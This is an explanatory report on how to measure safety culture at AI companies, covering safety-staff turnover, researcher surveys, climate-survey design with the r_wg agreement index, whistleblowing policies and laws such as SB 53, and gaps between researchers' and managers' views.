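Six of the 30 safety researchers left, a rate of 20%, compared with 10% for staff in general. These rates are more informative than the number of safety researchers who quit or their 2% share of all departures, the figures a journalist who looked only at the leavers might report. Even so, the difference could be luck. If each safety researcher had the same 10% chance of leaving as everyone else, three would leave in an average year, but six or more would leave about 7% of the time. Among ten such teams, there would be a better than even chance that at least one lost six or more researchers in a year, and news reports would focus on that team.

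Growth also complicates the departure rate. If the safety team grew steadily from 30 to 60 people during the year, its average size was 45, and six departures would be a rate of 13%. AI companies grow quickly. Robinson was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years, which suggests rapid hiring, high turnover or both.

The reasons for resigning also matter. Of the six people in the invented example, two might have left because they objected to a rushed release, two might have joined another company's safety team for more money, one might have gone back to university and one might have moved abroad with a partner. Only the first two departures would be much evidence about safety culture. The company would still have lost the other four people's skills, but the field as a whole might have lost very little.

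People who say nothing are the hardest to interpret. They may have no complaint, or they may have signed an agreement not to criticise the company, as in the case that earned Meta a poor mark for its treatment of whistleblowers. They may also own shares that would lose value if the public took their warning seriously. Some commenters on Robinson's essay complained instead that staff discover their principles once they have enough money. They proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. That would help readers judge how much money they gave up by resigning, although a wealthy person's account of a failed alarm may be just as accurate as anyone else's.

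A low number of resignations can even be a bad sign. A company with two or three safety staff can't lose many of them, and people who care strongly about safety may never apply there. Resignations can also improve other indicators when nothing has got better for the people who remain. If ten members of a 30-person team rate its safety climate at 2 out of 5 and the other 20 rate it at 4, the average is 3.3. If six of those ten leave, the average rises to 3.7.

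### What companies would have to publish

Most of these problems have fairly simple remedies, because the companies already hold the records.

| What to publish each year | What it would help outsiders find out |
|---|---|
| Full-time safety staff by task, under a fixed definition | Whether safety work grew or shrank |
| People who joined through hiring, transfers and renamed teams, listed separately | Whether growth came from relabelling |
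| Computing power that safety teams requested and received, and the company's total | Whether it kept a pledge like the one to Superalignment |
| Average staff numbers, resignations and dismissals, for safety teams and comparable research teams | Whether safety staff leave unusually often |
| Reasons for leaving, collected by an outside body | Whether they leave because of safety |
| Any limits on what leavers may say, and whether speaking could cost them their shares | How much to read into silence |

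Resignations among safety researchers should be compared with those among other researchers of similar seniority, because rival companies compete much harder for researchers than for most office staff. Someone outside the company should collect the reasons for leaving, since people tend to be polite to an employer whose reference they may need.

In a team of 30, yearly figures might reveal why a particular person left. Companies could combine three years of figures to protect privacy, which would also make them more reliable. If a fifth of the team left each year for three years, compared with a tenth of comparable staff, the chance of a gap that large arising by luck would be below 1%.

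## Asking researchers, and whether staff speak up

Few researchers ever resign in protest or talk to a reporter. To find out what the rest think, somebody has to ask them.

### Wanting more priority for safety

In a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, 47% said that safety research should have higher priority. In 2019, 68% of 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML said the same.

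The 2016 survey defined safety research as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than at making AI more capable. In the 2019 survey, it meant making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Almost any engineer wants a trustworthy system, and a company can sell one, so some people who would have rejected the older definition probably accepted the newer one.

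The wording probably doesn't explain the whole rise. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked the question with essentially the 2016 definition, and about 70% of respondents wanted more priority for safety. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers distrusted this survey because AI Impacts had received money from funders worried about existential risk. They objected to how the survey framed its questions on existential risk, so their criticism matters less for the question about priorities.

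No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the question. In the largest recent survey, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential risk is mostly not their main worry. This result doesn't show that the 70% has fallen, because a researcher who worries most about misinformation may still want more safety research.

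None of these answers commits a researcher to doing anything. A researcher can want society to spend more on safety and still expect somebody else to do the work. The next year, NeurIPS asked authors to write about the risks of their own papers, and many apparently spent little time on it.

Staff of AI companies can endorse safety practices that their companies have not adopted. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. Fifty-one replied, and on average 85% of them agreed with each statement. Staff of the companies agreed most, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.16 for academics. Yet several of the companies still lacked some of the practices years later.

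Agreement was lowest for some of the practices that would restrain a company most. The average was 0.4 for notifying other companies, 0.6 for avoiding sudden jumps in capability and 0.7 for letting other companies scrutinise one's work. A survey that asked only about unpopular measures like these would at least show differences between respondents, though it would still measure opinion.

People can also worry sincerely about the effects of their work and still continue it. In a podcast summary, Qureshi describes researchers at leading AI companies who admitted in off-the-record interviews that mass job losses were coming, but kept building the systems.

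### The 82% who stayed silent

In an October 2026 poll reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned the fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% the fear of losing their stake in the company.

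Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, ran the poll. The answers may still be accurate, but a marketing agency benefits from a figure that gets into the news, so readers should see the whole questionnaire and a full account of the sample before they rely on it. Much also depends on who counts as an AI worker, since someone who trains models at OpenAI and someone who sells chatbots could both claim to be one.

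The question was also broader than the headline, because it covered "a safety, capability, or accuracy" concern. A worker who said nothing about an exaggerated sales demonstration would therefore count as silent. In the same poll, nearly a quarter thought their company overstated what its AI could do, which suggests that such concerns are common.

Even if every answer was about safety, 82% of workers could have kept quiet at least once in a fairly open workplace. Suppose each worker has had ten concerns, with a 16% chance of keeping quiet about each. The chance of speaking up all ten times is 0.84^10, or about 17%, so about 83% would have been silent at least once. About 49% would have been silent more than once, which is also close to the poll's figure. These workers would still have raised 84% of their concerns. But workers could equally have had two concerns each and suppressed most of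 them, and we can't tell from the poll's headline figures which is nearer the truth.

Poll results also depend on who chooses to answer. If people who have kept quiet are three times as likely as others to fill in a poll about keeping quiet, a true figure of 60% will appear as 82%.

Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues (2025) also had to recruit volunteers for *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, a survey of working conditions in AI that reached 1,260 people, of whom 796 finished it. They describe how they recruited, so readers can judge how it affected the results. They offered gift cards, asked senior people at Apple, Google and Google DeepMind to encourage their teams to take part, and advertised at NeurIPS and through groups for under-represented researchers. They warn that members of those groups were probably more likely to respond and that some people may have skipped most questions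 to get a prize.

To measure credibly how often staff keep quiet about safety concerns, researchers would start from a complete list of the staff they want to describe, invite all of them or a random sample, and publish the response rate. They would also ask about each person's most recent concern instead of all of them, for example, "Think of the last time you had a safety concern about your team's work. Did you raise it, with whom, and what happened?" This would give managers the number they need. In the invented workplace above, 16% would answer that they had kept quiet.

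### Questions for a climate survey

A safety climate survey consists of many such questions about how a group works. Surveys of workers' perceptions of their workplace have tended to predict accidents better than surveys that also cover personal attitudes, so the questions should be about practice in the respondent's own team, preferably about recent events.

| Asks for an attitude | Asks about practice |
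|---|---|
| Is safety important to you? | Has your team postponed a training run or a release in the past three months to finish a safety test? |
| Do you feel free to raise concerns? | What did your manager do the last time somebody in your team raised one? |
| Does your company put safety first? | When a test and a deadline last clashed, which gave way? |

The questions in the right-hand column are harder to answer with a slogan, and several team members can answer them about the same event. If a team has had no conflict between a test and a deadline, its members need a way to say so, or they will have to guess.

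Some items should describe bad practice, so that agreeing with everything doesn't produce a good score. Abdulsalam and colleagues worded all their questions positively and listed the most favourable answer first, which may have raised the scores a little.

People also hold back concerns when they answer surveys. In *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, Levin (2026) describes a consulting firm whose staff filled in a short survey and then discussed the same subjects with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counts as a favourable rating, someone rated a subject favourably and then voiced a substantial concern about it. They often softened the concern or avoided assigning responsibility. The result may not apply to AI laboratories, but it suggests following up good scores with a conversation, ideally led by someone from outside the company.

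Removing names isn't enough to make a survey anonymous. Abdulsalam and colleagues recorded no email or internet addresses and published no result for fewer than ten people at one employer. Many research teams are smaller than that. Even in larger groups, averages can reveal one person's answer. If a department of 12 averages 3.5 on a question, its answers add up to 42. If a report also gives an average of 3.73 for the 11 who aren't managers, their answers add up to 41, and readers can work out that the manager answered 1.

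An outside body should therefore hold the individual answers and decide which averages are safe to release. It would need to know each person's team to check whether teammates' answers agree, because a climate is something a group shares.

### Do the answers agree?

A common check is an index called r_wg, which the psychologists Lawrence James, Robert Demaree and Gerrit Wolf introduced in 1984. It compares how much a team's answers vary with how much random answers would vary:

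r_wg = 1 − (observed variance / variance of random answers)

Answers chosen at random on a five-point scale, with each point equally likely, have a variance of (5² − 1) / 12 = 2. The index is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and about 0 if the answers vary as much as random ones.

Suppose five members of a team rate the statement "My manager postpones work when a safety test is unfinished" from 1 (never) to 5 (always). They answer 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3. The mean is 4, and the squared distances from it add up to 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of people, gives a variance of 0.5, so r_wg is 1 − 0.5 / 2 = 0.75. Researchers often treat 0.70 as enough agreement to report a team average, although the cut-off is only a convention.

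A second team answers 5, 5, 5, 1 and 4. Its mean is also 4, but the squared distances are 1, 1, 1, 9 and 0, so the variance is 12 / 4 = 3 and r_wg is 1 − 3 / 2 = −0.5. Researchers read a negative value as no agreement and usually record it as 0. A report that gave only the averages would make the two teams look identical. In the second, one person has had a very different experience of the manager, possibly because only that person has ever asked for a postponement. The low index is a reason to investigate the 1 rather than discard it as an error.

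High agreement can also be misleading. Most people avoid the bottom of a scale when they rate their own employer. If they picked at random from 3, 4 and 5, the variance would be only about 0.67, and r_wg would also be about 0.67, even though the answers reflected nothing they had observed. Against that baseline, the first team's agreement falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Small teams can also agree by chance. Five people choosing at random from the whole scale would reach an r_wg of 0.70 about 6% of the time, so a company with 50 such teams should expect about three false cases of agreement on any one question.

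Passing the test makes a team's average meaningful but not necessarily right. Workers can all wrongly believe that their workplace is safe, as the survey on Snorre A suggests.

### Who publishes a whistleblowing policy

Staff who won't raise a concern in a meeting may use a reporting channel, and outsiders can at least check whether a company publishes the rules for its channel. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a nonprofit that supports people who report problems at AI companies, found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published their rules. OpenAI had published its rules, but only after the press revealed that it made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it if they wanted to keep their shares.

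That November, Anthropic still had no public whistleblowing policy but planned to share more, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The AI Whistleblower Initiative later raised Anthropic's rating and found that four of the six companies had no published policy. One of the companies, which The Information did not name, sent the campaign's organisers a cease-and-desist letter.

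Publishing a whistleblowing policy lets outsiders find its weaknesses. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written before Anthropic published its policy, criticised OpenAI's policy for saying little about specific protections and for sending reports to the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. But a good policy may still go unused, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative stresses that its ratings cover only whether a policy is public. The campaign's second demand is for evidence that the policies work. According to its post *Call on AI companies*, no major AI company published such evidence when the campaign began, although companies in other industries did.

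### What the law protects

The California Legislature's *SB 53* protects some employees at the developers of the most advanced models. A company may not punish these employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists.

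SB 53's definitions limit its whistleblower protections. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An engineer on a product team who notices something dangerous may not qualify. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed, one of the late changes that led Winshell (2025) to use the title *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

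The institute still sees the law as a considerable gain, because staff can now report that a large developer isn't following its own safety framework or has made misleading statements about it. Before the law, breaking a voluntary promise was rarely illegal, and most whistleblower laws protect only people who report something illegal.

The EU's AI Act extends Europe's general whistleblower protections, but again only to reports of breaches of the act. The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector staff who warn of a danger that isn't yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the break-in and warned the government.

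Sayidali and colleagues favour a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without a 50-person threshold. They are advocates (Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative), but the gap they describe is real. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed similar protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

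Weak protection also makes a low number of reports harder to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement, and most people presumably wouldn't take that risk.

### Figures that would show whether a channel works

Some of the necessary records should already exist. SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation, and give its officers and directors quarterly summaries of reports and responses. Publishing yearly totals would take little extra work.

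Three figures would be the most useful, and each needs a safeguard.

| Figure | How it could mislead | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised per 100 staff | A rise may mean more danger or more trust | Ask staff in an anonymous survey how many concerns they kept to themselves |
| Time to answer | An automatic reply takes a second, and an average leaves out concerns that nobody answered | Publish the share that received a decision with reasons within 30 days |
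| Decisions changed | A company can count trivial changes | Have an outside auditor describe a random sample |

The mistake in the second row is easy to make because an average time to answer leaves out concerns that were never answered. If a company answers five concerns in a week each and ignores another five, its average looks excellent at seven days, but it has answered only 50% of the concerns within 30 days.

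As with hospital error reports, the best evidence of whether a channel for raising concerns works is what changed after staff used it. Some concerns are mistaken and shouldn't change a decision. But if staff raised 60 concerns in a year and none changed anything, either all 60 were unfounded or the channel mostly collects complaints without leading to action.

An outside body could also track what happened to the people who reported by comparing their promotions and departures over the next two years with those of similar colleagues. This would work only for people who gave their names. The share who do so may also indicate how much staff trust their managers, because those who trust them have less need to stay anonymous.

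### Researchers and their managers

In November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Researchers feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees of leading AI companies thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

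OpenAI replied by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model in house doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. It also pointed to its pretraining delay.

Two dozen sources can't show what thousands of employees think, and people who are worried have more reason to talk to a journalist. Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models altogether. Executives don't deny the danger in public. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, and quoted an essay in which Amodei called for a slower pace. So a survey that asked employees and executives whether AI is risky might find no rift. They seem to disagree about what the company will do when safety conflicts with growth.

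A climate survey could measure that if it reports researchers' and managers' answers separately. Suppose two companies each survey 80 researchers and 20 managers on the statement "This company would delay a release if staff found a serious risk".

| | Researchers' average | Managers' average | Overall average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Company B | 3.25 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.25 |

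The overall averages are the same, but Company B has a problem that Company A may not have. Its researchers are the most likely to notice a fault, and its managers, who decide on releases, are much more optimistic about what happens after that. A manager who believes that the company always listens has little reason to check. If the answers within each group had a variance of 0.5, r_wg would be 0.75 for each group but only about 0.63 for everyone together. By the usual cut-off, Company B has two safety climates and shouldn't report a single average.

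The gap is also less distorted than the average when everyone at a company rates it a little too generously, out of loyalty or because they own shares. Subtracting one group's score from the other's removes most of the excess, but not all of it, since managers are also rating their own work. Hospital surveys have often found senior managers more positive than front-line staff, so some gap is normal, and a company's gap is best compared with those of similar companies.

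A small gap can mean that both groups are complacent or that the most worried researchers have left. Managers who knew that outsiders were watching the gap could also close it by giving lower ratings. Before the results come out, the survey could ask managers to guess the researchers' average answer to each question, which would be harder to fake. If Company B's managers guessed 3.3, they would know about the disagreement but think the researchers were wrong. A guess of 4.4 would support the employees who call their executives out of touch.
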